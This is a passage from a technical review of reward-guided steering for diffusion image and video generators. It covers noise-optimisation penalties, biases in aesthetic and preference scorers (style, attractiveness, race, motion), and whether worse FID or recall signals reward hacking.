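| All zeros | Fails | Fails | No |
| All ones | Passes | Fails | No |
| Random values in sorted order | Passes | Passes | No |
| One random vector used for every seed | Passes | Passes | Each vector is, but the set is not |

The sorted vector is an extreme case, but reward gradients tend to have spatial patterns, as Hwang and colleagues pointed out. Tests that examine one vector at a time cannot detect the problem in the last row. If optimisation sent every seed to the same ordinary noise, all forty cups would be identical, but the penalty on each vector would stay low.

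Within these limits, DNO's penalty helps. Tang and colleagues rewarded brightness when the prompt asked for a black animal and darkness when it asked for a white one. With the penalty, the reward rose slightly more slowly, but the images matched their prompts better throughout the optimisation. When the aesthetic score was the reward, the penalty stopped HPSv2 and PickScore from falling and barely slowed the optimisation.

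### MIRA's case for constraining the images

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIRA* that no limit on the noise is enough, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. They conclude that a method has to constrain the distribution of the images directly.

Their proof uses a toy sampler in which each step multiplies the current value by θ and adds fresh noise of variance σ². For two starting noises z₁ and z₂, after many steps the KL divergence between the resulting distributions is close to

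(θ² − 1) · (z₁ − z₂)² / (2σ²)

With σ = 1 and starting noises 1 apart, the divergence is 1.5 nats for θ = 2 and 49.5 nats for θ = 10, so no single limit on distance keeps the divergence small for every generator. For any one generator, though, the divergence goes to zero as the noises come together. The proof covers only this linear chain, and the evidence for real generators is a set of example pictures.

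Another flaw in the argument is that a large change in the picture isn't necessarily drift from the base model. If a tiny change to the noise turns a mug into an espresso glass, both pictures are still ordinary outputs of the base model. DNO and ReNO penalise noise that looks atypical, not distance from the starting noise. If the optimised noises, taken together, still followed the Gaussian distribution, the pictures would follow the base distribution exactly, however far each noise had moved. The more serious weakness of these penalties is that they test too few properties of the noise, and only one vector at a time.

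### The score-based surrogate

MIRA subtracts β times a KL divergence from the reward. The divergence compares the pictures that could come from the optimised noise z with those that could come from the original noise z₀. Since nobody can compute it for images, Zhai and colleagues replace it with

E[ Σₜ σₜ² · (‖s(xₜ | z₀)‖² − ‖s(xₜ | z)‖²) ]

where s is the network's estimate of the gradient of the log density, and σₜ² is the variance of the noise at step t.

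The first step of the derivation is sound because the KL divergence between whole sampling paths is at least as large as the divergence between the final images, so limiting the first limits the second. The next steps replace the path probabilities with approximate score norms, and the resulting surrogate is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. It can even be negative, which a KL divergence can't be. Zhai and colleagues attribute the small negative values they saw to sampling error and leave the surrogate's accuracy as an open question.

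The penalty is also hard to interpret as a KL divergence for two further reasons. First, in the experiments MIRA optimises the noise at every step, as DNO does. Fixing all the noise leaves only one possible picture, and the KL divergence between two distributions concentrated on different single pictures is infinite. Second, the published algorithm computes the z₀ term before the first update and then keeps it constant, so it has no effect on the gradient and the penalty doesn't pull the picture back toward the original. In practice, the penalty rewards larger score norms along the sampling path. This may well discourage flat, empty pictures, but only the experiments can justify it.

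### Less drift, but also less reward

The main test used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 45 prompts of the form "generate an image of a fly", each with a different animal. MIRA and DNO both ran for 50 rounds with 100 denoising steps per image, and DNO used its noise penalty. The table gives average rewards.

| Method | Minutes per picture | Aesthetic score | PickScore | Brightness | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
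| Base model | 0.04 | 5.37 | 20.39 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-50 | 1.6 | 6.11 | 21.37 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| DNO | 5 | 9.04 | 25.57 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| MIRA | 5 | 5.65 | 21.16 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

DNO's aesthetic score of 9.04 is far above any score reached by selection, but the images were visibly damaged. For the prompt above, the picture no longer showed a fly. The failures were clearest with the darkness reward, where DNO produced almost entirely black pictures without the white cat in the prompt. MIRA kept the cat and still made the picture much darker. DNO's penalty didn't prevent drift in this test, and that result supports MIRA's conclusion better than the toy proof does.

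Zhai and colleagues measured drift with CMMD, which compares the CLIP features of two sets of pictures. Their reference set was 900 pictures from the base model, 20 for each prompt. CMMD was 0.281 for DNO and 0.063 for MIRA. They don't give the CMMD for a fresh batch from the base model, so it is unclear how much of MIRA's 0.063 is real drift.

The larger problem is that the two methods reached different rewards. MIRA raised the aesthetic score by 0.28 and DNO raised it by 3.68, so MIRA may have drifted less because it optimised less. Zhai and colleagues note that stopping early improves the match with the prompt but lowers the reward. A fair test would stop DNO at an aesthetic score of 5.65 and compare CMMD. Best-of-50 got a higher aesthetic score and PickScore than MIRA in a third of the time, and it can only return pictures that the base model made unaided. MIRA's advantage over selection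 is on brightness and darkness, where the base model rarely makes high-scoring pictures.

DNO's reward rises with the number of denoising steps while MIRA's stays flat, which they also treat as a sign of reward hacking. But DNO optimises the noise at every step, so more steps give it more numbers to adjust, which alone could raise its reward.

In a study with 100 volunteers, people preferred MIRA's images to DNO's in 80.3% of comparisons when the reward was the aesthetic score. On SDXL, with HPSv2 as the reward and 50 more complex prompts, MIRA won only 55.75% of comparisons with DNO. On SDXL-Turbo, it won 63.35% against ReNO. The smaller lead over DNO on SDXL may be due to the scorer. HPSv2 takes the prompt into account and the aesthetic predictor doesn't, so under HPSv2 DNO would lose reward by ignoring the prompt. The model and prompts also changed, so the cause is uncertain.

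Zhai and colleagues also compared MIRA with selection and particle methods, giving MIRA the same running time as each competitor. One of these, CoDe, selects among partly denoised images after blocks of denoising steps. The table shows how often GPT-4o, as judge, preferred MIRA to each method.

| Compared with | Aesthetic score | Darkness | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman–Kac steering, 16 particles | 58% | 76% | 73% |
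| DAS, 8 particles | 38% | 78% | 80% |
| CoDe, 20 candidates | 56% | 73% | 78% |
| Best-of-50 | 53% | 80% | 82% |

With 45 prompts, 58% is 26 wins and 38% is 17, so none of the aesthetic results clearly differs from chance. The darkness and brightness results are clear, and they fit the idea that gradients help most when good pictures are rare. GPT-4o also had instructions to avoid pictures that were oversaturated, completely black or completely white. This favours MIRA in the paper's other GPT-4o comparisons, especially those with DNO, because MIRA is meant to prevent such pictures.

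### Variety across seeds

None of the MIRA results shows whether different seeds produce more similar pictures. CMMD and the win rates measure drift and quality. Tang and colleagues ran their main tests with 1,000 seeds and reported rewards, prompt match and how typical the noise was, but not how much the pictures differed.

Eyring and colleagues did measure variety, using 50 seeds for each of about 100 prompts. Lower similarity means more varied pictures.

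| Model | LPIPS similarity | DINO similarity |
|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo, one step | 0.382 | 0.770 |
| SD-Turbo with ReNO | 0.246 | 0.712 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, 50 steps | 0.243 | 0.623 |
| SDXL-Turbo, one step | 0.391 | 0.835 |
| SDXL-Turbo with ReNO | 0.291 | 0.763 |
| SDXL, 50 steps | 0.351 | 0.700 |

Variety went up on both measures for both models, which is good evidence that 50 rounds of noise optimisation don't have to make the pictures more alike. It fits the idea that each seed moves towards its own nearby peak in the reward. But the one-step models started out less varied than the 50-step models they are based on, so they had variety to regain. The result may therefore not carry over to DNO on a 50-step model.

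Some of the added variety could also be drift. Eyring and colleagues suggest that ReNO adds structure to the noise and moves its mean away from zero, which makes the noise samples differ more from one another. If so, the noise would be atypical in a way that a length penalty misses. Other results suggest that ReNO mostly improved the pictures. When the researchers left one of the four scorers out of the optimisation, its score still rose for 74% to 98% of the pictures, depending on the scorer and the model. People preferred SD-Turbo with ReNO to plain SD-Turbo in up to 77% of comparisons.

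Kasaei and colleagues compared whole sets of pictures with COCO photographs:

| Model | FID | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 8.09 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| With ReNO | 10.12 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| With CARINOX | 12.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

CARINOX raised FID by 60% but barely changed coverage, and Kasaei and colleagues call the loss of quality and diversity minimal. Both scores compare images pooled from many prompts with photographs, so they don't measure whether images of the same prompt became more alike. But CARINOX's images matched their prompts much better. On 200 prompts, seven annotators gave it an average of 0.75 out of 1, compared with 0.62 for ReNO and 0.46 for SD-Turbo alone.

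### A learned correction with a KL bound

The penalties above apply to one noise vector at a time. Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, limit the distribution of the noises instead. Their method, LeNO, trains a separate network to predict a useful correction μ(z) for any starting noise and prompt. The generator's weights stay fixed. To make a picture, the program computes

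z′ = ‖z‖ · (z + a) / ‖z + a‖, where a = η · μ(z) + σ · (fresh noise)

so the correction changes the direction of the noise but not its length. In training, the program tries 32 versions of each correction with different fresh noise and shifts μ toward the ones that score best. It needs no gradient of the scorer.

Kim and colleagues prove that the corrected noises satisfy

KL(corrected noise ‖ Gaussian noise) ≤ η²/(2σ²) · E‖μ(z)‖²

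The proof has three steps:

1. If μ is zero, the corrected noise is still exactly Gaussian, because adding symmetric noise leaves every direction equally likely and the rescaling restores the original length.
2. A nonzero μ changes only the mean of a. The KL divergence between the two distributions of the pair (z, a) is the right-hand side of the bound.
3. Computing z′ from z and a can't increase a KL divergence, so the bound also holds for z′.

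Running a deterministic generator on z′ is another computation of the same kind, so the bound also covers the images, which is the limit MIRA sought. The bound would also rule out mapping every seed to the same noise, because the KL divergence would then be infinite.

The bound is useful only if it is small, and Kim and colleagues don't report it in nats. With their settings, η = 0.3 and σ = 0.2, the bound is 1.125 times the average of ‖μ‖². For it to stay below the 4.55 nats of best-of-256, the typical length of μ would have to be about 2 or less, while the noise has a length of about 128. The weight on the KL penalty was also only 0.01, and raising it to 1 reduced the gain in ImageReward from 0.25 to 0.01.

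On SDXL-Turbo, LeNO gained less reward than a long search but needed far less computation:

| Method | NFE | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 5.34 | 21.93 | 0.76 |
| LeNO | 2 | 5.46 | 22.72 | 1.02 |
| Best-of-800 | 800 | 5.71 | 22.99 | 1.20 |
| LeNO with best-of-50 | 100 | 5.95 | 23.19 | 1.44 |

Kim and colleagues measured variety with eight seeds for each of 100 prompts. The LPIPS distance was 0.598 for the base model and 0.594, 0.605 and 0.628 for the three trained versions. DINO distances also changed little, except for a rise of about 5% when ImageReward was the reward. Optimising any one of the three rewards also raised the other two on average, so the gains weren't specific to one scorer's errors.

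These diversity figures come from 800 training steps, but the listed schedule runs to 5,000, so a fully trained correction could reduce diversity further. They also don't cover the last row of the table, where best-of-50 selection would reduce diversity as it usually does.

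## The same styles and compositions across different prompts

If a scorer gives higher scores to images with golden light on a dark background, pictures of coffee cups, foxes and harbours all become more likely to have that look. Comparing seeds for one prompt can miss this change.

### One bonus for every prompt

Suppose a score has two parts:

r(x, prompt) = content(x, prompt) + look(x)

The second part depends on the image but not on the prompt, so the reward-tilted distribution for every prompt contains the same factor, exp(λ · look(x)). Any feature that raises look(x) becomes more common across all prompts, whether it is strong saturation, high contrast, a centred subject or a polished illustration finish. The LAION aesthetic predictor is the extreme case because it does not take the prompt as input, so its whole score belongs to the second part.

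A small example shows how images for one prompt can stay varied across seeds while images for different prompts become more alike. Suppose the base model uses warmer colours for a coffee cup prompt than for a harbour prompt. On a scale of warmth, the cups average 1.5 and the harbours −1.5, each with a variance of 1. Layout also varies within each prompt, with a variance of 10, but doesn't affect the score. The score is −(warmth − 1.5)², and λ = 1.

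| | Base model | Exact tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Average warmth of the cups | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average warmth of the harbours | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance within each prompt, colour and layout together | 11 | 10.3 |
| Variance of colour over the whole collection | 3.25 | 0.58 |

Variety within each prompt falls by 6%, while colour variety across the collection falls by 82%. The tilt divides the colour variance within a prompt by 1 + 2λ, which is 3 here. It also divides the gap between the two prompts' average colours by 3, so the variance between prompts falls to a ninth of its original value. Because this is the exact tilt, all of the narrowing is intended.

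### Choosing FLUX pictures with different scorers

Ma and colleagues compared scorers on FLUX.1-dev with DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts in 11 categories. They used 2,880 evaluations on each prompt, enough for 96 candidates, and kept the candidate rated best by the aesthetic predictor, CLIPScore, ImageReward or an ensemble of all three. The ensemble ranks the candidates separately on each score and picks the one with the best average rank. As a neutral check, a Gemini model graded each final picture from 0 to 100 on accuracy to the prompt, originality, visual quality, internal consistency and emotional resonance.

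| Scorer used for selection | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Ma and colleagues attribute the conflict between the aesthetic score and CLIPScore to the biases of the two scorers. The aesthetic predictor often gives higher scores to highly stylised pictures that depart from the prompt, while CLIPScore does not account for visual quality. The conflict remained with their local search methods. Zero-order search with the aesthetic predictor also ended with a CLIPScore of 0.69, and its ImageReward of 0.96 was slightly below the score without search.

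The Gemini grade still rose with every scorer, so the damage to individual pictures was small on these prompts. The ensemble did best, though its aesthetic gain was only about half that of the aesthetic predictor alone.

The second benchmark, T2I-CompBench, tests whether a picture has the right objects, attributes and positions. Ma and colleagues made two pictures for each of 1,800 prompts, using a search of 1,920 evaluations.

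| Scorer used for selection | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial | Numeracy | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.769 | 0.519 | 0.629 | 0.243 | 0.617 | 0.360 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.762 | 0.512 | 0.583 | 0.259 | 0.616 | 0.347 |
| CLIPScore | 0.801 | 0.572 | 0.701 | 0.299 | 0.646 | 0.370 |
| ImageReward | 0.830 | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.315 | 0.679 | 0.381 |
| Ensemble | 0.820 | 0.596 | 0.720 | 0.304 | 0.662 | 0.375 |

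The aesthetic predictor lowered five of the six scores. Texture fell most, by 7%, followed by complex prompts, by almost 4%. If the predictor rewards certain surfaces, selection would favour them even when the prompt asked for others, which would explain the drop in texture, but the benchmark can't confirm this. ImageReward beat the ensemble on every score, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the aesthetic predictor's contribution to the ensemble.

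The DrawBench test used one picture for each of 200 prompts, so it couldn't measure variety within a prompt. It could have shown whether pictures grew more alike across prompts, but the reported scores all rate each picture on its own. Even the originality score doesn't reflect whether a picture shares its lighting with the other 199. A direct test would average the colour, contrast and composition of each prompt's pictures, then compare how much those averages differ between prompts with and without selection.

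The modest losses on the other scorers support Ma and colleagues' claim that selection keeps each picture within the base model's range, but the claim doesn't cover the collection as a whole. If a tenth of the base model's pictures for every prompt had the golden-light look, about 20 of the 200 pictures would have it without selection. If the aesthetic predictor ranked pictures with that look above all others, selecting from 96 candidates per prompt would almost certainly give all 200 the look. The base model would have a one in 10²⁰⁰ chance of producing such a set without selection.

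### Biases in the scorers themselves

The golden-light bonus is invented, but researchers have found real ones by scoring existing pictures. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, ran the LAION aesthetic predictor on about 330,000 works of art. In the WikiArt collection, the median score was 5.97 for cityscapes, 5.90 for portraits and 4.94 for abstract paintings. By style, the median was 5.87 for realism and 5.05 for pop art. Of 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, a painter of Paris streets, 208 scored at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality, compared with one of 762 Picassos. The gap between realism and pop art is larger than the 0.59 points that Ma and colleagues gained from 96 candidates, so when a prompt leaves the style open, changing the style could be an easy way to raise the score.

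The same audit found cultural differences in how the predictor scored the Metropolitan Museum's collection. No work from the departments of Egyptian art, Islamic art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania reached 6.5. This may be partly because the predictor favours flat, figurative pictures, while these departments hold many three-dimensional objects. Only one of 37,709 works of European sculpture and decorative art reached the threshold. Taylor and colleagues traced the predictor's training ratings mainly to English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts.

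Scorers that take the prompt as input can also favor certain styles regardless of what it asks for. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, rewrote captions into prompts that asked for features such as blur, poor lighting or negative emotion. They gave each scorer one picture made from the original caption and one made from the altered prompt, and had it pick the better match for the altered prompt. A large vision-language model supplied the reference answers.

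| Scorer | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 97% |
| CLIP | 91% |
| PickScore | 85% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% |
| HPSv3 | 38% |

Preference scorers such as ImageReward and PickScore start from BLIP and CLIP, which are image–text models without preference training. The high accuracy of BLIP and CLIP suggests that training on people's preferences caused most of the errors, rather than difficulty in understanding the prompts. In a narrower test, Guo and colleagues edited happy faces to look angry, afraid or sad. When the prompt specified anger, HPSv3 chose the angry face only 19% of the time.

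The appearance of the people in a picture also affects its score. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and gave every picture the same caption. Attractiveness was the strongest correlate of the score for PickScore, HPSv2.1, HPSv3 and a fourth preference scorer called MPS, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.68. For ImageReward, the correlation was 0.30. The bias probably begins with the raters. In one study, 47 participants ranked real faces higher if they found them more attractive, even when told to judge image fidelity.

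Results on skin tone are less stable. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened or darkened the skin in pictures of faces and left the rest unchanged. On 54 synthetic faces, selecting the best of four versions by aesthetic score made the skin much darker, by 26 degrees on a standard scale of skin tone. On 210 real faces, the shift was 0.2 degrees and not significant. The unaltered real faces scored highest on average, so Xu concludes that the aesthetic predictor mainly penalises tampering. Claims about a scorer's demographic preferences are therefore doubtful if they depend on synthetic faces alone. But a steering method selects among synthetic pictures, so a bias caused by rendering faults could still change what the user receives.

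### Shifts in steered pictures

A biased scorer need not bias the outputs, since the prompt may fix the style or the base model may rarely produce the higher-scoring alternative. Lee and colleagues came closest to measuring convergence directly. They generated 32 pictures for each of 40 animal prompts and averaged the LPIPS distance over all pairs, regardless of prompt, so about 98% of the pairs compared pictures made for different prompts. DAS, the tempered particle method, raised the aesthetic score from 5.40 to 7.22 and left this distance at 0.65. Three fine-tuning methods lowered it to between 0.39 and 0.48, and two of them produced pictures with visibly repetitive backgrounds.

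So steering to a high aesthetic score doesn't always make pictures for different prompts look more alike, at least as measured by LPIPS. But LPIPS compares pictures location by location, so a fox and a heron in the same golden light would still score as very different. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the gross repetition seen after fine-tuning than against a shared style.

The clearest shifts in steered pictures concern people, and both studies used ReNO to optimise the starting noise. Mannering and colleagues used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" with HPSv2.1 as the reward. A separate classifier rated attractiveness from 0 to 1 in 5,000 pictures per model. After 20 steps, the average rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for the generator PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. The spread across pictures hardly changed, with the standard deviation for PixArt-α going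 from 0.14 to 0.13. On this attribute, optimising for HPSv2.1 shifted the whole set away from the prompt without making pictures from different seeds more alike.

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, studied prompts that named an occupation but no race or gender. They searched for starting noises that produced, for example, an Asian woman from "a photo of a doctor", and then optimised those noises for a higher reward. Optimising for HPS changed 89% of the pictures of non-White people into pictures of White people. The figure was 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. Pictures that began with White people almost always still showed White people afterwards.

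The shift could have two other explanations. The noises came from a special search and might be fragile, so that any further change would return the picture to the generator's usual doctor. But when the researchers minimised the reward instead, the pictures mostly kept their non-White classification, which suggests that the direction of the reward caused the shift. The race classifier also used CLIP features, and optimising for HPS or CLIP might have exploited errors in those features. ImageReward has a different architecture and still caused a large shift.

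HPS and ImageReward also ranked White people highest when scoring sets of existing images that differed mainly in race and gender, even for negative text such as "dishonest". Abdel Magid and colleagues suggest that this preference explains the convergence.

In tests with prompts that did specify race and gender, they also found that PickScore increased sexualised content. The share of pictures a classifier flagged rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

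Penalties on unusual noise offer little protection here, because a picture of a White doctor is an ordinary output of the base model and the noise that produces it is ordinary too. LPIPS and DINO distances, which rose under ReNO in the earlier tests, may not reveal the problem either, because neither measures who appears in the pictures.

### Less motion in video

For video, the best-documented shared trait is a lack of motion. Evidence from steered videos is still limited, and it concerns motion within clips more than similarity between prompts.

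Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, tested scorers on edited clips and three copies of each with less motion, two that held frames for longer and one that was frozen. A composite scorer that rewarded similarity between neighbouring frames gave its top score to a slowed or frozen copy in 97% of cases. Two learned video scorers did so in 76% and 80%. Random choice would give 75%, so the learned scorers seem nearly insensitive to motion overall, while the composite scorer clearly favours less of it. People preferred the original to the least slowed copy in 96% of votes.

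This bias also affected optimised videos. When Li and colleagues optimised an editing model's latents against the composite score, motion fell by 55%, although the videos matched the text better. Best-of-n, which only chooses among the base model's clips, caused no comparable loss of motion.

*NoisEasier* (Pu and Kong, 2026) reports a similar tendency in text-to-video generation. The method optimises the noise of a four-step video generator, and scorers for text match often pushed the videos toward static content. After Pu and Kong added a reward for local movement, optimising the combined reward increased the share of videos with substantial motion by 0.6 to 7.5 percentage points on three generators. This shows that optimisation can preserve motion when the reward includes it, but not how much motion the other scorers would have removed on their own.

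*Inference-Time Text-to-Video Alignment with Diffusion Latent Beam Search* (2025) gives motion more weight when the prompt describes more movement. A fixed bonus for motion would add movement even to a video of a still lake. The weights for colour or contrast in still pictures could be adjusted in the same way, since the right amount of each also depends on the prompt.

### Ensembles and corrected scores

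An ensemble helps when its scorers have different biases. Ma and colleagues' version averages each candidate's ranks, so a candidate that ranks 1st on aesthetics but 60th on the other two scores, an average of about 40, loses to one that ranks 10th on all three. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) found a similar benefit in models fine-tuned to fill in missing parts of pictures. Training one such model with HPSv2 alone made its pictures too bright and too intricate, with unnaturally vivid colours, while training with an ensemble gave more balanced results.

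Averaging can't remove a bias that all the scorers share. Suppose each of three scorers gives a style the same bonus b, plus an independent error with standard deviation s. The average still contains all of b, while the standard deviation of the error falls only to 0.58s. Combining PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 would therefore probably preserve the bonus for attractive faces. The two ReNO audits used one scorer at a time, whereas ReNO normally combines four. The usual version might shift people's appearance less, but the audits didn't test it.

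Mannering and colleagues tried to remove a known bias directly. Their corrected score is

corrected score = score + β₀ · attractiveness + β₁

The method sets β₀ and β₁ so that the adjusted scores are nearly independent of attractiveness but differ as little as possible from the originals. For HPSv3 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The method needs a separate measure of each bias, so it can't correct one that nobody has identified. The adjusted scores are also untested as a steering reward, where optimisation could exploit errors in the attractiveness classifier.

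Pu and Kong's calibration reduces the influence of general bonuses without naming them, although they designed it to catch errors such as swapped colours. A language model writes prompts that are slightly wrong, and the reward compares the picture's score for the right prompt with its scores for the wrong ones. With one wrong prompt, the calibrated reward is, up to a constant,

2 · r(x, right prompt) − r(x, wrong prompt)

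Putting in the two-part score from the start of the section gives

2 · content(x, right prompt) − content(x, wrong prompt) + look(x)

The weight on the right content doubles, while the bonus for the look stays the same. The bonus therefore has less relative influence, but it still favors the same look for every prompt.

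## Whether worse FID or recall shows reward hacking

When a steered set of pictures scores higher but has a worse FID or lower recall, reward hacking is an obvious suspect. The inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Steering raised the score.
2. FID worsened, or recall fell.
3. Therefore, steering exploited errors in the scorer.

Ma and colleagues reasoned roughly like this when they called the loss of variety in their ImageNet searches "verifier hacking". Whether the inference works depends partly on what hacking means. For He and colleagues, hacking requires that the pictures become worse than the base model's, and *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) leaves that judgement to people. If hacking just means lost variety, as it does for Jena and colleagues, the conclusion repeats the second premise and implies nothing about the scorer.

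A higher score is weak evidence of anything, because selecting for a score almost guarantees that it rises, even if the score is as meaningless as a checksum. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) measured the best score among k candidates, for k up to 500. With all three scorers, the best score followed α · log k + β, where α and β depend on the scorer.

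### The same pattern without steering

Both premises can hold when nothing has optimised for the scorer. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 15 to 50 denoising steps and no steering. More steps generally raised ImageReward, which they used only to measure quality. They computed FID against six image collections, with prompts matched to each. The last two columns give R², the share of the variation in FID that precision or recall alone accounts for.

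| Reference | FID as ImageReward rose | R² with precision | R² with recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ (faces) | Improved | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | Improved | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| MJHQ-30K | In between | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| ImageNet | Worsened | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Flickr30K | Worsened | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| COCO | Worsened | 0.68 | 0.83 |

On COCO, the score rose and FID worsened, but an evaluator would have been wrong to infer reward hacking. Lee and Pak attribute the difference between collections to how tightly each one clusters in feature space, which explains about 71% of the variation in FID's response to extra steps. That figure comes from six collections, and the prompts changed along with the reference. The COCO result is still a counterexample even if their explanation is wrong. The pattern also persisted with KID and with DINOv2 features, so replacing Inception wouldn't remove it.

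Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, looked for the source of the COCO result. Their method finds the cheapest way to transport one fitted Gaussian onto the other, then measures the average squared movement along each direction w in feature space:

FD(w) = E[(w · (x − T(x)))²]

Here T(x) is where the transport sends the point x. Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these values add up to FID. At 50 steps FID was 14.6, and one of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24% of it. This direction ran roughly from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject. It also accounted for two thirds of the rise in FID from extra steps, because the generated pictures became simpler on average than COCO photographs. A scorer that prefers one clear subject could also make steered pictures simpler, which many users would want.

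### FID and human preference

In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) tested FID against human rankings. For each of 100 COCO captions, they generated one picture with each combination of three models and three strengths of classifier-free guidance, and human annotators ranked the nine pictures. The win rates implied by FID had a correlation of −0.900 with those from the human rankings, compared with 0.917 for PickScore. They had expected FID's correlation to be near zero because FID ignores the prompt. Their explanation is that stronger guidance makes pictures more vivid, which people usually like, but also less like COCO photographs.

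The result is striking, but it rests on only nine data points, and guidance strength probably drove much of the correlation. The annotators were friends and colleagues of the researchers. They also compared individual pictures, so they couldn't penalise a setting for producing less variety across seeds. Part of FID's disagreement with them may therefore reflect a real loss of variety that they couldn't see.

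Later work supports this. Lee and Kim report that raising the guidance strength of Stable Diffusion 1.5 improves ImageReward but steadily worsens FID on COCO. In the Muse comparison described earlier, the version with the better FID was the one raters liked less. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that FID and human preference also disagree when FID is very low. People preferred real ImageNet validation photographs to images from the best generator in the human study, even though the photographs had a worse FID against the training photographs (1.68, compared with 0.77 for the generator).

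Lee and Pak recommend a tightly clustered reference such as FFHQ, a collection of faces. But *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites work by Stein and colleagues in which FID underrated diffusion models on FFHQ relative to human judgement. FFHQ would also be a poor reference for pictures of coffee cups. For detecting hacking, it makes more sense to use base-model pictures as the reference and ask people about quality separately.

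### Scorer errors and lost variety

Even when computed against the right reference, recall measures coverage, not whether samples exploit errors in the scorer. Lower recall and reward hacking can occur separately, and the experiments described earlier include an example of each combination.

| | Variety kept | Variety lost |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer right | DAS raised the aesthetic score from 5.40 to 7.22. LPIPS distance stayed at 0.65, and ImageReward rose from 0.90 to 1.07. | The twisted diffusion sampler got the highest class reward on CIFAR-10 by making nearly identical cars. |
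| Scorer wrong | ReNO with HPSv2.1 made faces attractive when the prompt asked for unattractive ones, with almost the same spread across pictures. | ReNO with HPS turned most non-White people into White people when the prompt named only an occupation. |

The evidence for the four cells is uneven. For DAS, "scorer right" means only that ImageReward agreed with the aesthetic predictor, not that people did. The cars were correct, but the class scorer may have made small errors. He and colleagues give a cleaner example of lost variety with a correct scorer, although it involves training. They trained a small diffusion model on a mixture of Gaussian clusters with a known reward, and the model collapsed onto a few high-reward clusters when the KL penalty was weak. The two ReNO cases concern particular traits, which ordinary recall might miss.

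Fine-tuning may be one reason it seems so natural to infer reward hacking from worse FID or recall. In the experiment that produced the DAS figures, Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with DRaFT, which reached the same aesthetic score of 7.22. Its LPIPS distance fell to 0.46 and its ImageReward to 0.19, although ImageReward varied widely between runs. Someone used to seeing both fall together could easily take a drop in one as a sign of a drop in the other.

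The cup example shows why we can't identify the cause from recall alone. Suppose one scorer correctly prefers backlit cups and another wrongly prefers cups with two handles on one side, and each kind makes up 10% of the base model's pictures. With best-of-16, the favoured kind makes up 81% of the selected pictures with either scorer. If the two kinds are equally varied, recall against the base model falls by about the same amount.

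### Evidence that would strengthen the inference

The most direct evidence of reward hacking is a fall in human ratings while the steering score rises. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (Guimarães and Perona, 2026) compared search methods, including DSearch, a tree search that branches from promising partial pictures. The comparison used four times the normal compute, with ImageReward as the steering score. Three annotators judged each picture on whether it matched its prompt, across 553 prompts.

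| Model | Method | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Judged to match the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Unsteered | −0.16 | 0.257 | 43% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Best-of-4 | 0.66 | 0.273 | 59% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DSearch | 0.78 | 0.275 | 51% |
| SDXL | Unsteered | 0.43 | 0.275 | 53% |
| SDXL | Best-of-4 | 1.10 | 0.290 | 68% |
| SDXL | DSearch | 1.19 | 0.301 | 65% |

DSearch beat best-of-4 on both scorers, but people rated it lower, by about 2.7 standard errors on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and only about 1.2 on SDXL. It also scored lower on GenEval with both models. HPSv2 also reflects appearance, so DSearch's higher HPSv2 score may reflect a real improvement that the annotators were not asked to judge. People still rated DSearch well above the unsteered model, so this isn't hacking in He and colleagues' sense, but it does show that some of DSearch's extra reward over best-of-4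 brought no improvement in prompt match.

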